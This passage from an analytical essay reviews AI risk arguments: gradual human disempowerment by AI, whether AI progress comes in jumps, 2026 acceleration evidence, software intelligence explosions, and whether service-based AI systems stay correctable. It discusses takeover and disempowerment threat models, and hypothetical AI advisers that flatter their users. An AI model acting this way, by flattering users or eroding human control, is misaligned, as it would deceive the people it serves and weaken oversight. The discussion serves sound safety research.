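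The objection about owners also applies to only a minority, because most people own little capital. If a few hundred executives, investors and officials stayed in charge while everybody else lost their say, collective influence would be gone. Davidson finds this version much more convincing and describes it as a distinct route to concentrated power, because nobody has to stage a coup. His criticism therefore does little to weaken the claim that most of humanity would lose control, although it does count against the claim that all of humanity would.

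### Loyal AI advisers

Davidson also gives the best statement of a more hopeful objection, which is that people about to lose power could have AI advisers that warn them, if developers can build AI that is honest and loyal to its user. He asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading laboratories would come to be disempowered, since they would want truthful advice, could afford it, and would hear that their rivalry was leading to disaster. It would help them reach an agreement that they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them draft and monitor it. Ordinary citizens could have AIs that represent their political interests.

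Kulveit answers by first asking whom the AI adviser serves. An AI that works for the American government might be loyal to the state as an institution, and officials would then approve its decisions without any real power over them. Or it might be loyal to the president personally, which would turn the republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects that the state and its citizens would fight this. Davidson asks in reply why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing power to the AI and change its goals. They probably could, as long as they still understand the system and can do without it for a while.

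Another co-author argued that well-informed leaders might choose to give up control. A ruler could accept a bargain for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI takes over. If some rulers accept, others have to do the same or fall behind before the hundred years are up. Even rulers who all prefer to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the benefits. A further reply granted that truthful, loyal advisers might be enough to prevent such failures, but asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers when good ones are available.

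Davidson then made the strongest case he could against his own objection. In a market with about twenty leading AI developers and hundreds of firms that adapt their models, customers might prefer AI that flatters them. Developers might stop offering frank advice on subjects that make them look bad, and might come to believe their own publicity. Those who still wanted the truth might control less than 1% of the world's wealth, and everyone else would take their warnings as insults. Countries could also find it hard to verify a deal, because one country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code, and the other would refuse until it could trust the inspector.

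He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to answers they can't check. A company's own employees also have strong reasons to want a truthful model, even if the company doesn't sell one.

The objection seems strong for people who already have power, and fairly weak for those who don't. An adviser mostly supplies knowledge. A dismissed driver with an excellent AI adviser may know which law would help, but still needs a legislature to pass it. AI could help a million drivers organise, which would matter a lot while their votes counted and they had labour to withhold. One participant in the discussion suggested that advisers would also give better warning of outright ruin than of a slow relative decline. This seems right, since a warning that you will starve is much clearer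 than a warning that your grandchildren will have less say than they could have had.

Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people's interests and can still compete, along with human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and ways to measure how much influence people retain. The dispute is largely over whether such delegates would be developed by default and early enough.

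### Revolt and differences between countries

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist much more than Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh suppose. In Jedlička's view, they describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows or reverses a process, so the societies they describe drift passively towards disaster.

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may organise better than weavers could. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists",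 whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost theirs.

People also respond to what they expect. When customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Fear of superintelligence could likewise cause an upheaval before superintelligence exists. Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity", and it could prevent superintelligence from ever being built.

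The criticism that these scenarios contain only self-reinforcing feedback is too strong when applied to Kulveit and colleagues. Their second claim is that votes, purchases and strikes, the kind of feedback Jedlička wants to see, have kept institutions aligned with human interests so far. They argue that this feedback weakens as AI replaces people. They also consider revolution, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

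The disagreement is therefore mainly about timing. If people revolt while employers and armies still need them, Jedlička could well be right. But he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking, one of his own examples, were often short-lived. Industrial workers did much better later, when they formed unions and won the vote, but by then factories depended on them. That history supports both Jedlička's claim that people resist and Kulveit and colleagues' claim about why resistance works.

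Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. He doubts that disempowerment would be what Kulveit and colleagues call "global and permanent", because AI is spreading through societies with different laws and histories. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. A country that kept people in important roles would show its neighbours that it could be done, and their citizens might demand the same. A few such countries would be enough to prevent worldwide disempowerment.

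This protection is weaker if countries compete for survival. Restricting AI may leave a country with a poorer economy, which its voters might accept, but they might not accept a weaker army, which may also result. Differences between countries also don't protect people in the countries that choose badly. For example, China's control over AI companies may protect the party's influence without giving ordinary citizens any more influence.

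Jedlička does not claim to know how this would end. He allows that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out without apparent warning. His paper gives good reason to doubt a smooth path to disempowerment, but it offers no estimate of how often resistance would succeed.

### Does a slower path help?

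The argument for gradual disempowerment depends mainly on two conditions. AI must be able to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, and competition or some other pressure must make institutions use it. The argument can hold whether AI advances in small steps or large ones, and whether it comes from one supplier or many. Competition among suppliers, on which Hanson relies, may even add to the pressure. The argument would fail if people stayed indispensable, or if societies found a way to protect human influence that did not depend on human work. Economic data can help establish how far automation removes people's leverage.

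Speed could still matter. Davidson argues that people can mostly wait to address a gradual loss of influence until it appears. A coup or an AI takeover may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it, but a gradual loss would give people years to study the problem, with much better AI to help them. They would also have a very strong motive to act if all of them stood to lose.

This argument is right about warning and speed, but it depends on people still having enough influence to act. Those who have already lost it may be unable to respond, however good their reason. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the first stages look like success and that the signs of trouble come later, when the best time to respond may have passed.

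Suppose that people's leverage is proportional to the share of work that still needs them, and that a society takes ten years to organise and pass effective laws once it becomes alarmed. If AI takes over 20% of the remaining human work each year, only 11% is left after those ten years (0.8¹⁰). At 5% a year, 60% is left (0.95¹⁰), so on these assumptions the slower path gives people a much better chance of keeping control.

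But suppose that people become alarmed only when at least 4% of the remaining work disappears in a single year. At 2% a year, nobody becomes alarmed, even though half the work is gone after about 35 years and 70% after 60. On these assumptions, the middle speed is the safest because it is fast enough to alarm people but slow enough for them to respond.

The numbers are invented, and real societies can also react to losses that build up slowly. A very slow path would give people time to find new kinds of work that AI could not do, which would preserve their leverage. But the example shows that time helps only if something prompts people to use it.

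Extra time also lets dependence grow. If a hospital replaces its schedulers with AI, it can probably rehire them a year later. After twenty years, many of them will have retired, nobody will have trained successors, and the hospital may have been rebuilt around the software. Jedlička gives fossil fuels as an example of a risk that became clear only after societies were deeply committed. Economies took well over a century to go from coal-fired workshops to widespread cars and power stations. Societies spent most of that time building more engines, and by the time most people understood the danger to the climate, almost everything they did relied on fossil fuels.

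Beliefs may change in a similar way. Davidson doubts that culture could shift far enough for people to accept their own disempowerment, partly because radical changes often happen when an older generation dies off, and he does not expect that here. Whether he is right depends on how long the change takes and how long people live. If lifespans stayed much as they are now, most people who remembered running a company or a ministry without AI would be dead after fifty years, and their successors might not think there was anything to restore.

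A slower path therefore seems safer if people use the early years, while employers and governments still need them, to set up lasting protections. These could include broad ownership of capital, legal limits on automated policing, or a regular count of which decisions people still make and could take back. If they wait for clear harm, the additional years may mostly make it harder to change course. Jedlička's late revolt would be in the worst position, because after decades of quiet automation the rebels might face machines. The Luddites faced soldiers, who could at least in principle have refused to fire.

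## Has AI progress come in small steps?

Hanson and Tomasik both assume that AI improves in small steps. If one laboratory made a huge advance, its customers would have no comparable supplier to switch to, and nobody would have sold a slightly weaker version first. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the assumption less, though Narayanan has made his framework conditional on no future discontinuity. The history of technology supports the assumption fairly well. The record of AI in 2026 is harder to interpret, because progress has become much faster on several measures.

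### Small innovations and the citation test

Hanson starts from research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value usually comes from many small advances. He thinks computer science and AI have followed the same pattern. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, but wants evidence from anyone who expects AI to be one of them.

Hanson also proposed looking for that evidence in citation counts, since bigger advances tend to attract more citations. In most fields, the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its leading papers should be further ahead of the rest than leading papers in other fields are. He expected machine learning's distribution to look like that of other fields.

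Hanson noticed a weakness in the test himself. Citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then collect about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better, and every field would show the same curve. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that patent data might be more relevant. The uniform curve is a reason to doubt the test, since Hanson believes that some advances were exceptional. It would help to know whether the nuclear physics of the 1930s and 1940s has an unusual citation curve. If it doesn't, citation counts can't be used to detect the kind of exception that people worry about.

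A commenter on Hanson's post used the same example to make a different objection. Many small improvements led to the first nuclear bomb, but none of them alone increased the explosive power of any device. Together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Research can therefore advance in small steps even when its most important effect appears all at once.

AI Impacts looked at results instead of citations. It found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seemed to be rare on measures of technology that people cared about. Its investigation was unfinished, but it had verified around five cases and knew of several other likely ones. These are hard to turn into a rate because there is no natural list of all the measures that could have jumped. But their apparent rarity suggests that anyone who expects a large jump in AI needs a specific reason.

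One possible reason to expect a sudden jump in AI progress is that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea. AI Impacts finds this reason weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, has since given it a little more support. Pachocki writes that most techniques in modern AI draw on one much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, even though modern AI looks like ordinary software, with separate techniques for separate abilities.

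This matters for Hanson's argument because separate parts smooth out progress. If a product has a hundred equally important parts and engineers double the quality of one, the whole product barely changes. But if all its abilities depend on one process, improving that process can raise nearly all of them at once. Each improvement may still be small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, participants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, or about one every nine days.

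### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky offered it as evidence that AI progress comes in large jumps, because it played better without human knowledge of Go and improved very quickly without redesigning itself.

Hanson replied that one large gain should hardly change anyone's view of how large gains usually are, just as one big earthquake should hardly change a seismologist's view of earthquakes. He said two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence, and so would citations that were unusually concentrated in a few papers. Yudkowsky asked on a podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending", and whether people would find out that Hanson was wrong before it was too late.

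Hanson's two tests are a reasonable answer to the first part of that question. AI Impacts gave a similar answer, saying it would expect more discontinuities around the arrival of AGI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. It had not established whether AlphaZero, the successor that could play several games, met this condition. Playing many games with one system was impressive, but it is unclear how hard anyone had tried to do it before.

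Hanson seems right that a single case proves little. But his comparison to earthquakes is awkward for him, because a few large ones do most of the damage. A city that estimated the typical earthquake correctly, and prepared only for that, would not be ready for a large one.

### General ability as a shared cost

Barnett, who thought people could handle most problems if progress was gradual, later described how small research steps could produce one large change in the economy. If automating each task in the economy, such as translation, stacking boxes or driving, cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable task and automate the others slowly, as the economy grew enough to pay for them.

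Now suppose it costs $999 billion to build an AI with general ability, and $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task still costs $1 trillion. But the next 99 together cost $99 billion, so spending about 10% more automates a hundred tasks instead of one. Even if researchers had spent the $999 billion on thousands of tiny improvements, none of which looked like a leap, the economy would still go from hardly any automation to a great deal in a short time.

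Barnett's example fits the way companies now build AI, since they train one large model and adapt it to many uses. Its weak point is the assumption that general ability is worth nothing until it is complete. Barnett acknowledges that generality comes in degrees and that each version of GPT was more general than the last. He guessed in 2023 that developers would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation to get from AI that could barely automate a few valuable tasks to AI that could automate almost everything. At the lower end of that range, he expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Adapting a law firm or a hospital to AI can also cost much more than adapting the AI to the work, which would make the economic change more gradual.

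### Pretraining loss in 2026

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

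This looks like a change of slope. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' formula, that puts progress about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. Even if we count all the models from those nine months as a single advance, this jump is slightly smaller than the 2007 jump in computer chess and less than half the size of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare.

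The old rate was also unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a mundane explanation for what came next in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use computing power that had built up in the meantime. If this is right, the steep part of the curve largely reflects a backlog and should flatten out when the backlog is gone. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Techkoll reports that METR thinks the difference between the two companies may be partly because Anthropic's loss had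 kept falling in the years before.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks it probably isn't, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

### Loss and ability

Pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. This large gain did not all come in one step, since OpenAI released another reasoning model, o1, between the two.

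In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither METR's capability index nor the one from Epoch AI, a research group, shows a break at that time. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, and that improvements in this skill can raise scores while loss hardly changes. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a given loss still rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models.

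The capability indexes did become steeper, but earlier. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. In November, METR reported on research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

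A November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI doing research, because AI agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's might have come from adopting the same technique later. On this explanation, the best available models now improve about twice as fast as before, not four times as fast.

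Both explanations describe a change of slope, but a new technique speeds up progress once, whereas progress may keep getting faster if AI is speeding up its own development.

### Delegated research and missed forecasts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more direct evidence about AI's share of research. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

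Two figures seven months apart can't show whether the rise was sudden, part of a faster trend or the continuation of an old one. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. If so, 46% understates the progress. Monthly figures for a fixed set of tasks would be useful.

The amount of AI-written code is a poor substitute for such figures. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, says that researchers at Anthropic, which he co-founded, now produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. METR estimates that progress at the company is only about two times faster, so progress has evidently not sped up in proportion to the amount of code.

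The writer Benjamin Todd has looked for signs of acceleration since before these figures appeared. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. In October 2026 he scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone, including him, had expected too little progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

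Todd's scoring compares events with what people predicted, so it doesn't establish that progress jumped or changed slope. A discontinuity is a departure from the past trend, and forecasters can underestimate even a steady trend. Test scores also tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as a test runs out of questions that models can't answer. Anyone who extrapolates from the slow early period will underestimate the scores that follow.

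### The software intelligence explosion

If research done by AI caused much of the recent acceleration, progress might continue to speed up. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, examines whether progress would get faster and faster once AI could do all the work of improving AI software, even if the stock of computer chips stayed the same. Forethought calls this kind of acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

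Better software speeds up AI research by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software quality takes more work than the last.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing. But suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Then the first doubling takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third a little over one. If nothing intervened, infinitely many doublings would be over in eight months.

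The returns to software research, r, capture this balance. They are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, they get longer.

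Epoch AI's central estimates of r are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating resources), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these, and reports that preliminary work on language models points to a value at least as high. The estimates use the number of researchers as a measure of effort, and the one for image recognition is based on the computing power needed to train an AI, not to run it.

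The range of r for image recognition implies very different speeds of progress. If the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant, a thousandfold improvement (about ten doublings) takes three months when r is 2.4, five months when it is 1.4, and about two years when it is 0.8. Even the case that Forethought calls a "fizzle" would be extremely fast at first by ordinary standards.

A fixed supply of chips could still hold progress back, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and because training a new model can take months. Forethought replies that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, and could keep doing so. Such reductions help less with ideas that only work at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that multiplies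 efficiency by 1.1 in small training runs but by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. If the number of chips stopped growing, developers would find fewer such gains, and past data would overstate how productive software research would then be.

Davidson thinks this bias is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. He is guessing about how companies measure, and asks them to publish the data.

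Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also discusses the findings at Anthropic, where progress roughly doubled in speed although training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the most extreme version of the chip objection, that extra research labour barely helps. It does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips would cap progress at several times today's speed. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but writes that "it could still go either way".

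He adds that people who doubt AI's role in the speed-up should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. That seems right if the higher productivity lasts. But if Anthropic benefited mainly from one new technique, as nostalgebraist suggests, the speed-up is weak evidence about how hard the next one will be to find.

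In this model, each improvement comes only a little sooner than the last. Even without a jump at any point, people could face as much progress in a few months as now takes years.

### What a smooth curve can hide

No measurement from 2026 shows a single model ten years ahead of the old trend, so the assumption that AI improves in small steps has held up reasonably well so far. But the steps have been coming faster, and their size on a graph is a poor guide to how much difference they make in use.

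If a job has 100 steps that all have to go right, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never finishes it. At 99% it finishes a little over a third of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes nine times out of ten. An employer would see useless software turn into a capable worker, even though its accuracy on single steps rose only modestly.

The length of tasks that AI can complete alone has also grown steadily, doubling about every four months, or eightfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At this rate, an AI that could do an hour's work last year can do a full working day's work this year. Its user no longer has to check the result every hour, and may not check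 it until evening. METR's own researchers find such progress increasingly difficult to track, as stated in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

AI Impacts considers another way the use of AI could change suddenly. An AI can fully replace a worker only once it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. For example, a self-driving car safe enough to drive everywhere might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts responds that new technology can usually help people before it replaces them, which spreads the change out. This is often true, and Tomasik expects the same. But an employer may still go from needing some workers to needing none when AI gains the last missing skill.

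Smooth progress helps people prepare only if they know which points on the curve matter. Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Yet when OpenAI published its curve, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A laboratory could therefore forecast its next model's loss accurately and still not know whether that model could break into another company's systems.

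## Do systems built from many software parts stay correctable?

Developers can't always predict which abilities a new model will have, but this matters less if they can withdraw a release that goes wrong. Software engineers routinely release a small change, watch what happens, and restore the previous version if something breaks. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could develop even superintelligent AI in much the same way.

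### Drexler's case for AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) replaces the usual picture of one extremely capable agent with a large collection of AI services. Each service performs a bounded task with limited resources and time. In his main example, a superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, philosophy and chemistry, but its task would still be to translate text, and gathering money or power would not help it do that. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

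Drexler thinks people could control such a collection partly because they could inspect the connections between services, even if they couldn't understand how any service works internally. An engineer could see what information a service receives and which other services it calls.

Development would also stay separate from use. A different process would train the next version of the translator, and developers could test that version thoroughly before releasing it. The version that customers already use would not rewrite itself. Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of development, so basic research could become very fast, but each finished product would stay the same long enough for somebody to check it.

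Drexler doubts that competition would force leaders to give up their most important decisions to AI. Speed matters in tactical choices, such as when to fire a missile or sell a share, but strategic choices usually leave time for a person to pick from the options that AI suggests. This view reflects what Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, describes as a cornerstone of Drexler's thinking, a deep rejection of anthropomorphism. Drexler sees no reason why great intelligence should take the form of a person-like agent with plans of its own.

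Drexler acknowledges that services could be harmful. Criminals could use them, companies could make them addictive, and somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent. He also warns that connected services might together start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, which he says needs more study.

### Would large systems outperform small services?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that services would stay competitive. In his summary of the report (2019), he wrote that deep learning had shown that a system trained "end-to-end" on a whole task works better than one with a structure that people designed. End-to-end systems had already done better in image recognition and language processing. He expected services to arrive first because they need less computing power, but he expected a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once someone could build one.

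Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many tasks don't divide into neat parts. He used writing the post itself as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He accepted that an AI might have parts, but expected parts that people could understand to lose out to whatever structure training discovered.

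This creates a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo also expected firms to replace people for the sake of efficiency. A chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy, or on another AI's execution of it, is a cost to the firm, which might end up as one system with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

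In a comment on Shah's post, Wei Dai argued that a service with a bounded task can still be dangerous. A service that plans a cure for cancer has a bounded task, yet its plan might do terrible harm. A person who reads the plan can reject it, but this protection lasts only as long as the owner tolerates the delay. Someone in a hurry could remove that step and send the plan straight to the machines that carry it out.

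In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson defended Drexler with an argument from economics. He noted that both sides think it is easier to see and control the connections between services than what happens inside them. They disagree about how large an efficient service has to be. Economists have long asked a similar question about firms, which can make a component or buy it. A firm usually does better to make the component if it has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions, or if it is hard to write a useful contract for it. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with a dominant monopolist, but Hanson says most scholars today don't think this would happen even without regulation. He thinks people who expect huge, unstructured AI systems are making a similar mistake.

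### General models and teams of agents

Shah was largely right about individual models. One model can now translate, write code and answer legal questions, and Barnett's cost example helps explain why developers build AI this way. But with such general models, it is much harder to infer what a service could do from the inputs it receives. An agent that receives only invoices may run on a model that was also trained on thousands of pages about computer security. In 2023, Drexler accepted that general models had weakened his argument that a single broad system would be more complicated than a collection of services, though he didn't think they had refuted it.

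Companies use these models in a way that looks more like what Drexler described. One agent may write a program while a second tests it and a third reviews it. Drexler still maintains in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people can steer superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without agents that pursue their own agendas. Agents in a team mostly exchange code and ordinary language, which people can read, although agents can write far more than anyone has time to read. The use of these readable formats is evidence, at least so far, against Ngo's expectation that readable connections would be uncompetitive.

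Agents have also made it harder to separate development from use. Shah worried in 2019 about systems that learn or plan while they are working. Agents now do both, since they keep notes and read one another's work. An agent can therefore behave differently on Friday than it did in Monday's test, even though its developer has not changed the underlying model.

Hanson's argument has held up in one respect, because thousands of businesses buy access to AI models and very few make their own. But so few companies supply those models that the market hardly consists of small, separate services. Even if every supplier were small, the whole system could still be hard to correct, because a small firm's product can cause great damage if enough other things depend on it.

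### Slow gains and small releases

Software has a long history of gradual improvement. In the 1960s Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, a very large operating system for IBM computers. In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, he predicted that no single advance in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

Brooks distinguished the essential difficulty of software, which is working out exactly what it should do, from accidental difficulties such as awkward programming languages. Tools mostly remove the accidental difficulties. If these take up half of a programmer's time, a perfect tool only doubles output. A tenfold gain would be possible only if they took up at least nine tenths. Brooks thought earlier tools had already removed the worst of them. He advised teams to start with a simple program that works and let it grow.

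Anthropic's experience roughly fits this argument, since its code output has grown much more than its pace of progress. But Brooks assumed people would do the essential part. If AI also becomes good at deciding what software should do, his argument no longer implies a limit.

The practical case for small steps comes from software releases. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, each with a 1% chance of causing a fault. If it releases them all together, there is a 63% chance that something breaks, and any of the 100 could be the cause. If it releases them one at a time, about one release in a hundred breaks, and the team knows which change to undo.

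DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams about this for years. In its 2024 report, the best-performing group released software 182 times as often as the worst-performing group. Its releases were an eighth as likely to fail, and it recovered from failures about 2,300 times as fast. The best teams' advantage came mainly from recovering quickly. The figures imply that they had about 23 times as many failed releases a year (182 ÷ 8) but spent only about a hundredth as much time dealing with them.

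These figures exaggerate the benefit of frequent releases, because DORA grouped the teams by the same measures it then compared. Of the two middle groups, the one that released more often had the higher failure rate (20% compared with 10%). RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, reports that the failure rate had long been an outlier among DORA's measures. In 2024 DORA therefore added another measure of stability, the share of a team's releases that are unplanned and made because of problems in live software.

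AI coding tools have strained this way of working. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in the speed and volume of releases and a 7.2% fall in stability. A year later, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability (Google Cloud, 2025). Teams with loosely connected software and quick feedback benefited, while teams with tightly connected software and slow processes saw little or no benefit. Google (2025) found that 95% of respondents relied on AI, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote.

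More recent figures look worse, though they come from companies that sell tools for measuring software teams. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI now writes more than half of the code that teams accept into their software. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which includes 2026 data on 22,000 developers, reports that serious incidents per accepted change more than tripled. The typical change grew by half, the median time spent in review rose 441%, and 31% more changes went through with no review. The data don't show that AI caused all of this, but larger changes and less review would likely weaken the benefits of small releases, and DORA's surveys are consistent with this.

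### Systems that nobody dares to replace

The computer scientist Meir Lehman reached a less encouraging conclusion about gradual change. He and his colleague Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of a large operating system, and from 1974 Lehman set out general laws of how software develops. According to two of these laws, a program in use becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep changing it, and it becomes more complex as they change it unless somebody works to simplify it.

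Lehman and Belady found that the number of components grew steadily from release to release, but that the number each release affected grew exponentially. This makes repairs harder. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks estimated that fixing one fault has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another. If that chance is p, removing a fault for good takes

1 ÷ (1 − p)

repairs on average. That is 1.25 repairs at 20%, two at 50% and ten at 90%. A team can therefore make only small, sensible changes and still find after some years that it spends most of its time on repairs.

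Under Lehman's law, a system grows more complex as it changes unless people work to simplify it. Managers tend to put this work off because customers don't notice it. AI might make it much cheaper, which could be one of AI's more useful effects on control.

When nobody has done the work, replacing the system can be frightening. The American tax authority has kept its main records of individual taxpayers on the same system since the 1960s, despite repeated attempts to replace it. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers from its former owner's computers to a new platform over one weekend. Many customers couldn't use their accounts, and service did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined the bank almost £49 million. Given such examples, an organisation can reasonably decide to keep a system that it wouldn't choose today.

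### Three small causes of large failures

The failures below happened much faster. Each began with a minor part of a much larger system, and that part followed its instructions.

The first was the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which Tomasik cites. According to the two American regulators that investigated it, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The order was large, but it was only a little over 1% of that day's trading in the contract. The small part was a rule inside the program that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

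High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. Their trading pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, although a similar sale earlier that year had taken more than five hours. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the contract began to recover.

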